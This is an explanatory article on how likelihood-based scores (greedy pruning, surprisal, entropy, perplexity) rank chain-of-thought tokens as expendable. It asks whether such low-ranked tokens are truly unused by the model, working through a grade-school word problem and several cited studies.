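# Are reasoning tokens that a likelihood ranking marks as expendable causally irrelevant to a language model's computation?

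## How can a token in a model's written reasoning matter to its answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. These models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out some working before the answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. Each token takes computing time, so researchers have looked for tokens to cut. Some methods rank tokens using the model's own probabilities, and the expendable tokens are the ones ranked first for removal. Whether an expendable token did nothing while the model was producing its answer is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing what a token can do.

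GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems like this one: Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? A model might write the following trace and then answer 72.

> Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May. So she sold 24 clips in May. Altogether that makes 48 + 24 = 72.

A human reader could skip the middle sentence, which only restates the 24.

### Writing one token at a time

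Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same question gives the same trace every time. Usually it samples, which means it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the clips problem can produce different traces.

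In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, because only what is on the board survives a reset. They might also do several steps in their head and write only the last one, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Similarly, only the tokens written so far carry information from one step of the model to the next.

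### Hidden states, attention and the KV cache

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, and has its own vector at each layer, called its hidden state. The vector starts out representing the token itself, and each layer adds to it. Only one component, attention, brings in information from other positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in the same textbook's chapter on transformers).

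Attention works as follows. From the hidden state at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

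Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. After one more matrix multiplication, the weighted sum of values goes into the hidden state at *i*. Each layer has many such attention heads, with different weights. Later positions never feed into earlier ones. In the clips trace, the hidden state at the last equals sign can hold information from everything to its left, including the question and both sentences before it. The hidden state at "48/2" can hold information only from the question and the words up to that point. It can't use the 72 written at the end of the trace, although the model might already have computed that number from the question.

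So a hidden state contains information about more than the token at its position. In the textbook's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the hidden state at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". Similarly, the hidden state at "she" in the clips trace may contain information about the number of clips as well as the pronoun.

The keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so programs store them instead of recomputing them at every step. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text (*Hold Onto That Thought*, 2025). Levy and colleagues note that the model could rebuild the whole cache from the tokens, so the cache saves time but adds no information.

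The cache makes it possible to remove a token in two different ways, which Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) distinguish in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*. One is to delete "she" from the text and run the model again, so that it computes every later hidden state without the token. The other is to delete only the cache entry for "she", but later positions may already have copied the relevant information from it.

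### Likelihood, surprisal and teacher forcing

The likelihood of a text under a model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people take logarithms and add. The surprisal of a single token is minus the log of its probability:

$$I(t) = -\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, "all" in the textbook's example has a surprisal of 0.82 and "that" has 2.53. A token with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01. Some models split numbers into single digits, and for such a model the 4 in the restated 24 would be about as predictable as that token, because hardly anything else could follow "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May. So she sold 2".

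Teacher forcing gives these probabilities for a text that already exists. Jurafsky and Martin define the term for training, where the model predicts the next token at each position and is then given the correct token, whatever it predicted. The same procedure can score any fixed text, including a trace with a token missing. One can delete "she", feed in the rest of the trace unchanged, and see what probability the model gives to 72.

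The model generates no text during this scoring. The score measures how probable the old text is without "she", not what the model would have written next if the word had been absent. Even if the model would have continued differently, it still receives the old continuation, token by token.

The word "she" and the digit 4 in the middle sentence are good candidates to be marked expendable. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that their greedy pruning method, which deletes one token at a time while keeping likelihood high, removes pronouns early, and that ranking by surprisal removes predictable digits early. The two rankings may disagree about either token.

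### The token as text that the model reads later

Most obviously, a token can matter because later steps depend on which token it is. Suppose someone changes the first 24 in the clips trace to 34 and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written result would restate 34 and arrive at 82.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to multiply multi-digit numbers and to find the most valuable path through a grid of numbers. Then they replaced one intermediate value in a trace with a random one. In many cases, the later steps and the final answer changed as they would if the model were computing with the new value. For instance, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451.

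The replacement worked less often in multiplication than in the grid problem, and the most common reason was a shortcut. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed accordingly, but the result of the step stayed the same, apparently because the model multiplies a number by 1 by copying it instead of collecting the digits it has just written. So a model can need its trace for a task and still ignore particular numbers in it. The experiment used one small model that had learned a fixed format for each task, so it is hard to guess how often an ordinary chat model does either.

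A model also doesn't have to read a token the way a person does. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...) from the earlier ones. A variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would work just as well, but anyone who read the written numbers literally would be misled. This is a thought experiment, not evidence that models do arithmetic this way, but it means that a word that looks like padding could in principle carry information the model uses.

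### The token as a place to compute

Every token gives the model one more position at which to run its layers. The model can compute something there and use the result at later positions through attention. The token's identity hardly matters for this purpose, and a dot might work as well as a word.

Researchers have tested this by replacing the trace with dots. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model this way on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its accuracy did not improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that dots can match written reasoning on certain artificial tasks. The transformers in that study were small and had been trained specifically to use the dots, so the result left open whether ordinary models do anything similar.

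At least some larger models answer more accurately when given meaningless filler tokens. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler between the question and the answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose from 21% to 24%. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots as filler, and scrambled sequences did worse.

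Brauer and colleagues also converted the hidden states over the dots into the tokens they would predict. In the addition problems, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second number later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

Even if a number can be found in a model's hidden state, the model may never use it. To test whether it does, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number, and copied the keys and values at the dots from one question's run into the other's. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might give for the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer outright. What the model stores at the dots therefore affects its answer, though the low rate of full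 swaps suggests that it relies on much else too.

This fits the claim that only tokens carry information from step to step. A dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but the hidden state there depends on the whole text before it, so the model could always recompute that state from the tokens.

The words of an ordinary trace may not serve the same purpose as the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down, and the values did not spread out as they had over the dots. This suggests that in the clips trace, 24 would appear in the hidden states at the equals sign before it, and there is less reason to expect part of the sum at "she".

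The evidence on punctuation in ordinary text is also mixed. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer short logic questions and then set hidden states to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In five of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, the model answered well with only the hidden states at the punctuation and failed without them. The same was true of one of the 24 layers in a DeepSeek model much smaller than V3, and of no layer in Google's Gemma.

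*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from a text consistently lowers performance. But deleting a token also removes its position, so we can't tell which of the two the model was using. Both studies also used text that the model was given, and the results might be different for a trace it wrote itself.

### The token as a choice that steers the rest

A token can also matter by changing what the model goes on to write. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model answering a question about the British head of state. Once the model has written the current year, the name it will give is almost fully determined. It will name Queen Elizabeth if it wrote "The current year is 2021" and King Charles if it wrote 2024.

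Researchers searched for forks in the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning tokens where a different choice would change the likely final answer. They had the model write one answer, then substituted each of the other reasonably probable tokens at each position. For each substitution, they had the model write many continuations and compared the final answers. In one question about an actress, the correct answer remained the most common up to a particular token, after which nearly all continuations gave the same wrong name. Many forks were at content words, as one would expect, but others were at punctuation marks, at spaces, or at the choice between "that" and "who".

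The clips trace has a plausible fork at "So". Had the model sampled "Wait" there, it might have gone back over the division, and a longer trace would have given it more chances to make or correct a mistake. The 4 is a poor candidate for a fork. If its probability is 0.99, only about one run in a hundred takes a different token at that point, so in normal use the choice of token there rarely changes the rest of the trace. But we can't infer from low surprisal whether the model reads the 4 from a later position, or whether it computes anything at the 4's own position.

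Teacher forcing completely hides steering because it supplies a fixed continuation. If we delete "So", the input still contains the text that the model originally wrote because of "So".

### What a low rank leaves open

A token may not matter in any of these ways. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it. The clips problem is easy enough that a capable model could get 72 straight from the question, in which case the whole trace might have no effect on the answer.

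Suppose, though, that someone deletes "she" and the model still gives 72 almost the same probability. The model may never have used the word. Or it may have done part of the addition at that position during the original run and, with the word gone, done it one position later. The likelihoods could look the same in both cases, so a ranking can show that deleting a token barely lowers the likelihood, but not whether the model used the token. Singh and Hakkani-Tür themselves write that their pruning ranks are "not intended as faithful or causal explanations" of what goes on inside the model.

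## How does a likelihood-based ranking decide that a token is expendable?

Greedy pruning tries deleting each token in a trace in turn and computes how likely the remaining text is under the model. It then permanently deletes the token whose absence lowers the likelihood least, and repeats the search on the shorter trace. The order of deletion is the ranking. Other methods need far less computation, and some score a token without ever deleting it. As a result, the first token one method discards may be one that another method would keep to the end.

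### The greedy pruning loop

Singh and Hakkani-Tür start with a question $Q$, a finished trace $R$ of $n$ tokens and an answer $A$. They choose a likelihood to preserve, called the objective, and a fraction $\rho$ of the trace to keep. The model that computes the likelihoods, called the pruner, is by default the one that wrote the trace, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. For each question they sampled ten responses and took one at random from those with the right answer, so they have no rankings for traces that ended in a wrong answer.

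The loop goes like this:

1. Start with all $n$ tokens.
2. For each remaining token, compute the objective with that token deleted and everything else in place.
3. Permanently delete the token whose deletion left the objective highest. The first token to go gets rank 1, the second rank 2, and so on.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when only $\rho n$ tokens remain.

The method ranks only the tokens it deletes, which is 30% of the trace when $\rho = 0.7$. It also never restores a deleted token or evaluates deleting two tokens together. For example, deleting a pair of brackets might barely lower the likelihood, but deleting only one leaves the other unmatched, so both may remain through many deletions.

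In each round, the pruner runs over the text once (one forward pass) for every remaining token. Pruning a trace of $n$ tokens to a fraction $\rho$ of its length takes $(1-\rho)n$ rounds, or about $(1-\rho)n^2$ passes. For a 250-token trace pruned to 70%, that is 18,750 passes, or about 16,000 allowing for the trace getting shorter. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed roughly 20 hours on eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to prune 8,000 GSM8K traces of about this length to 70%, which is about 72 seconds per trace on one chip.

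Longer traces require much more computation. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, wrote nearly 16,000 tokens per question on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. Pruning one such trace to 70% would take about 75 million passes, each over a far longer text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür suggest deleting several tokens per round, or estimating the likelihoods from attention patterns, which predicted them well. But their rankings come from short traces by small models.

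### ANS and JOINT

Singh and Hakkani-Tür use two objectives. Under ANS, only the probability of the answer counts:

$$\text{ANS} = \log P(A \mid Q, R_K)$$

Here $R_K$ is whatever remains of the trace. Under JOINT, the probability of the remaining trace counts as well:

$$\text{JOINT} = \log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

The pruner computes both ANS and JOINT by teacher forcing. In the clips problem, ANS is the log probability of the answer 72 given the question and the remaining trace. JOINT adds the log probabilities of the remaining trace tokens.

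ANS has a loophole. The clips trace ends in 72, so a model could get the right answer by copying that number, even if the rest of the trace were removed. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, looked for such copying when they fed shortened traces back to models, and found that a quarter to a half of the accuracy came from restated answers.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür use JOINT by default, so most of their results on expendable tokens come from JOINT. They compared the two objectives on GSM8K by training a weaker model, Llama2-7B, on traces that Qwen2.5-7B had written and pruned. Llama2-7B answered more accurately after training on traces pruned with JOINT than on traces pruned with ANS.

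### What JOINT rewards

JOINT is a sum of log probabilities, one for each remaining token of the trace and the answer. Since surprisal is minus the log probability, JOINT is minus the total surprisal:

$$\text{JOINT} = -\sum_t S_t$$

Now delete token $i$. The tokens before it keep their surprisals, because the model scores each token only from what precedes it. The term $S_i$ drops out of the sum. Every later token $t$ gets a new surprisal, $S_t^{(-i)}$, computed without token $i$ in its context. So the change in JOINT is

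$$\Delta_i = S_i - C_i, \qquad C_i = \sum_{t>i}\left(S_t^{(-i)} - S_t\right)$$

Deleting a token changes JOINT by the token's own surprisal minus the extra surprisal its absence causes later. In each round, greedy pruning deletes the token with the largest $\Delta_i$.

Here are some invented numbers for two tokens in the clips trace, "she" and the first 24, treating 24 as a single token:

| Token | Own surprisal | Later cost | Change in JOINT |
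|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2.3 | 0.4 | +1.9 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 5.0 | −4.9 |

The word "she" is fairly surprising because the model could easily have written "Natalia" or "that" instead, but the rest of the trace reads almost as well without it. The 24 after "48/2 =" is nearly certain, but deleting it leaves "48/2 = clips in May", which is very odd.

Deleting "she" raises JOINT, because every token in the trace lowers the sum a little and deleting the token removes that penalty. Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe their method as removing the tokens whose deletion degrades the likelihood least, but under JOINT a deletion often need not degrade it at all.

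Deleting a predictable token, such as one with a surprisal of 0.01, can raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.01 unless its absence makes the later text more probable. JOINT therefore starts by deleting tokens that were hard for the model to predict and whose removal barely lowers the probability of the later text.

This ranking can miss tokens that steered the reasoning. Suppose that after the first sentence the model had sampled "Wait", at a probability of 1%, and continued with "let me check: half of 48 is 24". The surprisal of "Wait" is 4.6. Without it, "let" is a bit less expected at the start of a sentence, but the words after that are about as predictable as before, so suppose the log-likelihood of the later tokens falls by 1.5. Deleting "Wait" then raises the total log-likelihood by 3.1, and greedy pruning would delete it even before "she". Yet "Wait" may be the only reason the model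 ran the check. JOINT doesn't count this effect, because the check stays in the text when the pruner scores the deletion.

A high later cost is hard to interpret too. Most of the 5.0 for 24 might fall on the word "clips", which is strange straight after an equals sign, and hardly any on the answer. We can split the later cost into a part for the rest of the trace and a part for the answer:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{JOINT}} = S_i - C_i^{\text{trace}} - C_i^{\text{answer}}, \qquad \Delta_i^{\text{ANS}} = -C_i^{\text{answer}}$$

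If only 0.2 of the drop in log-likelihood from deleting "24" falls on the answer, ANS drops by only 0.2. ANS doesn't include the deleted token's own surprisal, so "she" loses its advantage.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) masks one sentence at a time and records the change in perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) separately for the answer and each later step, instead of adding the changes together. It then finds the sentence that matters most to the answer, the earlier sentence that matters most to that one, and so on back to the source text. The resulting chain still shows dependence only within text that has already been written.

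### Ranks shift as the trace shrinks

Leave-one-out deletion, an older and simpler method, is the same as the first round of greedy pruning. It deletes each token from the complete trace, records the change in likelihood, and puts the token back. This takes $n$ passes and scores every token in the context in which the model wrote it. Greedy pruning uses the complete trace to rank only the first token it removes. It ranks the sixtieth using a text with 59 tokens missing, which the model never wrote.

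Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested how much re-ranking matters on 1,000 GSM8K traces, using JOINT and Qwen2.5-7B. They divided the pruning into stages that each removed 10% of the trace. At the start of each stage, they ranked the remaining tokens by the effect of deleting each one, then counted how many of the top-ranked tokens the method deleted during that stage. They did the same with a frozen ranking, computed once on the complete trace. The fresh rankings consistently predicted the deletions better, especially at intermediate lengths.

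Repetition is one likely reason. The clips trace contains 24 three times. While the first two copies are both present, deleting one may hardly affect how predictable the third is, because the model can get the number from the other. Deleting the remaining copy may then make the third much less predictable. So one copy could get an early rank and the other a late one, even if the model had relied on both equally, and a tiny difference in likelihood could decide which comes first.

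Leave-one-out deletion goes wrong in a different way here, since deleting either copy alone has little effect and both therefore look expendable. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tested whole steps instead of tokens and found that at most 8.9% were individually critical in any combination of model and benchmark, and that none were for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. But being able to remove any one of ten steps doesn't mean that all ten can be removed together. The share of critical steps was lower on the harder MATH-500 benchmark than on GSM8K for three of the four models, which the paper attributes to each step making up a smaller part of a longer trace.

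### Scoring by surprisal

The scores that take the least compute can be calculated without deleting any tokens. A single teacher-forced pass over the trace gives the surprisal of every token, and one can then remove the least surprising ones.

This idea comes from Selective Context, a method for shortening documents and conversations that Li, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2023). They add up the surprisals of the tokens in each phrase or sentence and keep only those whose total is above a chosen percentile. They reason that a model can infer predictable text from its surroundings and so doesn't need to be given it.

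Selective Context favours keeping tokens with high surprisal, whereas JOINT favours discarding them. With the invented numbers above, Selective Context would discard 24, at 0.1, well before "she", at 2.3, and JOINT would discard "she" well before 24. The two rankings use the same model probabilities but differ on which token is more expendable.

A token's score also depends on its position. Li, Dong and colleagues noticed that models tend to give later units lower surprisals, so they scored each sentence separately. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's surprisal baseline instead uses the whole preceding trace. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) mention as known limitations that such scores tend to be low near the end of a sentence and use only the context before the token.

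The second limitation matters more for our question. The model computes the surprisal of "she" before the rest of the trace exists, so the value would be the same whether the next sentence relied heavily on the word or never used it. Surprisal therefore reflects how much later steps used a token only to the extent that unpredictable tokens happen to be the useful ones.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, score a whole reasoning step by the surprisal of its first token. They argue that a surprising first token often starts a new line of reasoning, while a predictable one tends to continue the previous line. They first have a language model shorten a long trace, using a short direct solution as a guide. Then they score the remaining steps once and remove the lowest-scoring ones until the trace fits a token budget.

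In the clips trace, whether the second sentence was kept would depend only on the word "So". If the model had written "Wait" instead, that word's high surprisal would protect the whole step. This treats forks more sensibly than JOINT does, but it relies on what surprising words usually do without testing whether this one did it.

### Scoring by entropy

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

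$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x_{<t})$$

In the textbook example with four possible words, the entropy is 1.21 whichever word the program picks, but the surprisal depends on the word. If a model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.99 and the program happens to draw a 3, the surprisal is high but the entropy is still near zero, so an entropy ranking would mark the mistaken 3 as routine.

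In practice the two scores often pick the same steps. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned traces by each score and compared the results. At a pruning target of 0.3, 85% of the steps kept under either score were kept under both. By the same measure, the overlap between entropy and LLMLingua-2, a classifier trained on GPT-4's judgements of which words matter, was 53%.

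Li, Zhong and colleagues define the entropy of a step as the sum of the entropies at its tokens. They also propose dividing by the number of tokens, because long steps otherwise score high just for being long. They replace the lowest-entropy steps with a skip marker and have the model answer from what remains. To justify this, they prove a bound on the information that a step $S_j$ can carry about the answer $A$:

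$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

The left side is how much the step reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has all the other steps. If the earlier text almost determines the step, the step can't add much.

The bound is correct, but it ignores the computation needed to extract the information. In a long addition, each digit may be almost certain given the digits just before it, so the step has very low entropy. Someone with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from the written step, but the model may be unable to get the last digit without writing out the others. The bound is also only an upper limit, so high entropy doesn't show that a step matters.

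Papamichalis and Ruane raise another difficulty. The entropy at a position mixes up uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about content. They set aside a list of connectives and formatting tokens, such as "so" and "wait", and let $s$ be the total probability of the next token being on the list. Then the entropy splits exactly:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{\text{list}} + (1-s)\,H^{\text{content}}$$

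The first term measures uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, the second about which connective, and the third about which content token. At the start of the second sentence of the clips trace, the model might spread its probability over several connectives even though the number 24 is settled. Raw entropy would then be higher there than in the middle of a difficult calculation. In the models with mathematical pretraining or distillation that Papamichalis and Ruane tested, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions.

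Researchers disagree about which end of an entropy ranking to remove. On 50 mathematics problems, Li, Zhong and colleagues could replace up to 80% of the steps, lowest entropy first, without losing accuracy, but accuracy was worse when they chose steps at random. Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, cite other work that removes high-entropy tokens instead. They tested removing low-entropy and high-entropy sentences with six models and several benchmarks, and neither method reliably beat random choice. They tested none of the DeepSeek models that Li, Zhong and colleagues mainly used, so both results could be right. But their test was broader, and it suggests that entropy doesn't reliably identify even the steps a model can do without.

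### Deleting whole steps and measuring perplexity

A step's own perplexity is another score that can be computed without deleting the step, but here too, whether a high or low score marks a step as expendable depends on what kind of unwanted steps the trace contains. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing the lowest-perplexity steps worked fairly well when the unwanted steps were redundant but harmless. When they were out of place and confusing, removing the highest-perplexity steps worked slightly better.

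Other methods delete a step and measure what happens to the perplexity of something else. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, look at the answer. Their score, PIR, compares the answer's perplexity without step $i$ to its perplexity with it:

$$\text{PIR}_i = \log \frac{\text{PPL}(A \mid R \setminus s_i)}{\text{PPL}(A \mid R)}$$

PIR applies leave-one-out deletion to reasoning steps. Because the log of perplexity is the average surprisal, a step's PIR is the fall in ANS when that step is deleted, divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

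Xiao and colleagues use both a step's type and its likelihood-based score to decide whether to delete it. They first sort the steps into four kinds, partly by looking for characteristic phrases and partly with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They never delete a step that moves the solution forward, whatever its score. They consider deleting only steps that check a result, try a second method or correct an error, which made up 29% to 40% of the tokens in their three datasets.

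In the paper's illustration, the method keeps a checking step with a PIR of 0.5 and removes an error correction with a PIR of −0.9, because the answer is more probable without the correction. Error corrections are hard to judge with this kind of score. The model may have found the right path only because it wrote the correction, but the steps on that path remain after the correction is removed, and they may be enough to make the answer probable.

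Cui, He and colleagues (2025) greedily remove steps from traces intended as training data in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They delete the step whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity, score the remaining steps again, and repeat. This is close to JOINT, except that perplexity uses an average over tokens rather than a sum. The two give the same ranking when every candidate is a single token, because all the shortened texts are equally long. Steps differ in length, so the average and the sum can rank them differently.

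Suppose a text of $N$ tokens has a total surprisal of $T$, and a step of $k$ tokens has a surprisal of $S$ and a later cost of $C$. Deleting the step raises the total log likelihood whenever $S > C$. But it lowers the perplexity only if

$$\frac{S - C}{k} > \frac{T}{N}$$

A step counts as expendable only if its surprisal, minus the surprisal that removing it adds to the later text, is higher per token than the average for the whole text. A long run of predictable arithmetic doesn't meet this condition, even if the later text would be just as likely without it.

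Cui and colleagues also saw that deleting a step can leave a later number unexplained. In one of their examples, a class has 40 students and 4 are absent. If the step 40 − 4 = 36 is deleted, the next step begins with 36 × 3/4 without showing where the 36 came from. So when deleting a step raises the perplexity beyond a set threshold, they have a language model merge it with a neighbouring step, which here gives (40 − 4) × 3/4. They keep the merged version if its perplexity is lower than with plain deletion, so the content of a removed step may survive in its neighbour. They stop removing steps once the perplexity passes a second threshold.

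They justify using perplexity with a correlation. When they removed random steps from the worked examples in a prompt, higher perplexity went with lower accuracy on three kinds of mathematics problem, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.997 for a Llama model. Zeng and colleagues object that perplexity mostly measures how fluent a text is, not which steps are logically necessary. Both can be true, because a prompt with a gap in its logic usually reads badly too. But removing a step that matters only to how the text reads would also raise the perplexity.

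### Which scores involve an intervention?

Scoring tokens by deleting them is a limited experiment that changes the input and measures the result. Surprisal and entropy only describe the model's probabilities during an ordinary run.

| Score | Deletes text to get the score? | Scores again after each removal? | What goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | No | No | The most predictable tokens or phrases |
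| First-token surprisal | No | No | Steps with the most predictable opening |
| Step entropy | No | No | Steps with the lowest entropy |
| Leave-one-out deletion | Yes | No | Tokens or steps whose loss does least harm |
| PIR | Yes | No | Checks, second methods and corrections that help the answer least |
| Stepwise perplexity | Yes | Yes | The step whose loss leaves the lowest perplexity |
| Greedy pruning | Yes | Yes | The token whose loss leaves ANS or JOINT highest |

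Nearly all the deletion scores measure the effect of a deletion with the later text held fixed. One exception is the version Cui and colleagues use for worked examples in a prompt. They delete the same step from every example, let the model write new solutions to a few dozen other questions, and average the perplexity of those solutions. The model can then write something different, but the method tests a step in a prompt example rather than one in the model's own trace.

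Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, intervene without deleting text. They set a token's hidden states to zero and define its necessity by how far the answer's likelihood then falls.

The ranking also depends on which model computes the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues computed PIR with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and a Gemini model had written. Selective Context likewise uses a smaller model to choose the text that a larger one will read. Even a perfect intervention on the scoring model would show only which parts of the text that model depends on, and the model that wrote the trace may have depended on different parts.

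## Which tokens are ranked expendable, and what does success without them show?

Greedy pruning tends to remove pronouns early and keep numbers and equations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found this pattern in 1,000 GSM8K traces. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, label every token by its role in the reasoning. The table below applies their six labels to the clips trace and shows what happened to each kind of token under JOINT.

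| Kind of token | Example from the clips trace | Under greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic mathematics | 48/2 = 24 | Mostly stays, even in heavily pruned traces |
| Arithmetic in words | Altogether | Goes faster than average |
| Narration of the reasoning | So | Goes at close to the average rate |
| Names and objects | Natalia, clips | Goes at close to the average rate |
| Grammar | in, full stops | Goes at close to the average rate |
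| References back | she | Goes early |

The average here is the share of the whole trace that the pruner has removed. If that share is 30%, random deletion would have removed about 30% of each kind of token. When GPT-5 mini labelled the traces a second time, on average more than 90% of the labels matched the first set, which is good enough for broad patterns like these.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each produced this pattern when pruning their own traces, and it fits how JOINT works. A digit in an equation is often easy to predict, so deleting it saves little surprisal, and later numbers may become much harder to predict without it. Deleting a pronoun usually saves more surprisal and has less effect on how predictable later tokens are. Words like "half" and "twice" are probably deleted early because a nearby equation contains the same information.

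### The same traces under other scores

Ranking by surprisal gives nearly the opposite result for mathematics. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that it removes symbolic mathematics early and keeps an above-average share of narration and arithmetic written in words, which are harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they cut GSM8K traces in half by deleting the least surprising tokens, only 33% of the numbers remained, fewer than with random deletion, while words like "so" and "therefore" tended to stay. Their own score, MIST, computed from hidden states, kept 75% of the numbers.

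TokenSkip, another compression method, ranks tokens with LLMLingua-2, the classifier trained on GPT-4's judgements, rather than by the likelihood of the trace. In Singh and Hakkani-Tür's comparison, TokenSkip removed nearly all the pronouns early and grammatical words soon after. But it kept symbolic mathematics at roughly the same rate as names and arithmetic in words, so it separated the categories much less than greedy pruning did. Both methods would probably rank "she" as expendable, but greedy pruning would probably rank "24" further above "clips" than TokenSkip would.

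Even two scores from the same model's hidden states can rank tokens differently. MIST combines how much the answer's likelihood falls when a token's hidden state is set to zero with how much it rises when that state is copied into a run without the trace. Zhao and colleagues ranked the tokens in 100 traces from MATH, a set of competition problems, by each measure separately. The top 30% of the two rankings overlapped by 28%, about as much as two unrelated rankings would.

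Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Think Better, Not Longer*, use another likelihood score, which measures how much each token raises the log probability of the correct answer. Their training method penalises tokens that lower this probability. Suppose a model has reached the correct answer, 72, and then writes "Wait". The word might briefly make 72 less probable, and so get a negative score, even if it starts a useful check.

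### Changing the objective or the pruner

Singh and Hakkani-Tür also changed one part of greedy pruning at a time, using traces that Qwen2.5-7B had written. When they replaced JOINT with ANS, which counts only the answer's likelihood, pruning still kept symbolic mathematics longest and removed pronouns early. But all the differences between token types shrank, and pruning removed names, narration and arithmetic written in words at nearly the average rate.

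A likely reason is the loophole in ANS. While "= 72" remains, deleting almost any other token hardly matters, so tiny differences decide which token is deleted first. Under JOINT, the same deletions can have large effects on the rest of the trace.

Next they kept JOINT but had Llama2-7B do the pruning. It is an older and much weaker model that solves 25% of GSM8K problems, compared with 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. The pruning still kept numbers and removed pronouns early. However, it now removed names and objects more slowly than average instead of slightly faster, and it removed grammatical words faster than before.

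So Qwen2.5-7B might prune a name from one of these traces as expendable while Llama2-7B keeps it. But Qwen2.5-7B wrote the trace only once, before anyone ranked the tokens, so the ranking can't change what it did with the name. If the two rankings differ on whether the name mattered, at most one can be right. A claim that a token is expendable is therefore incomplete without the score and the model that computed it.

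### Training weaker models on pruned traces

Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested their rankings mainly by training a weaker model, the student, to produce pruned traces and the answers. A stronger model, the teacher, wrote the traces and usually pruned them too. The researchers reasoned that the student should learn less if pruning had removed what matters for reaching the answer.

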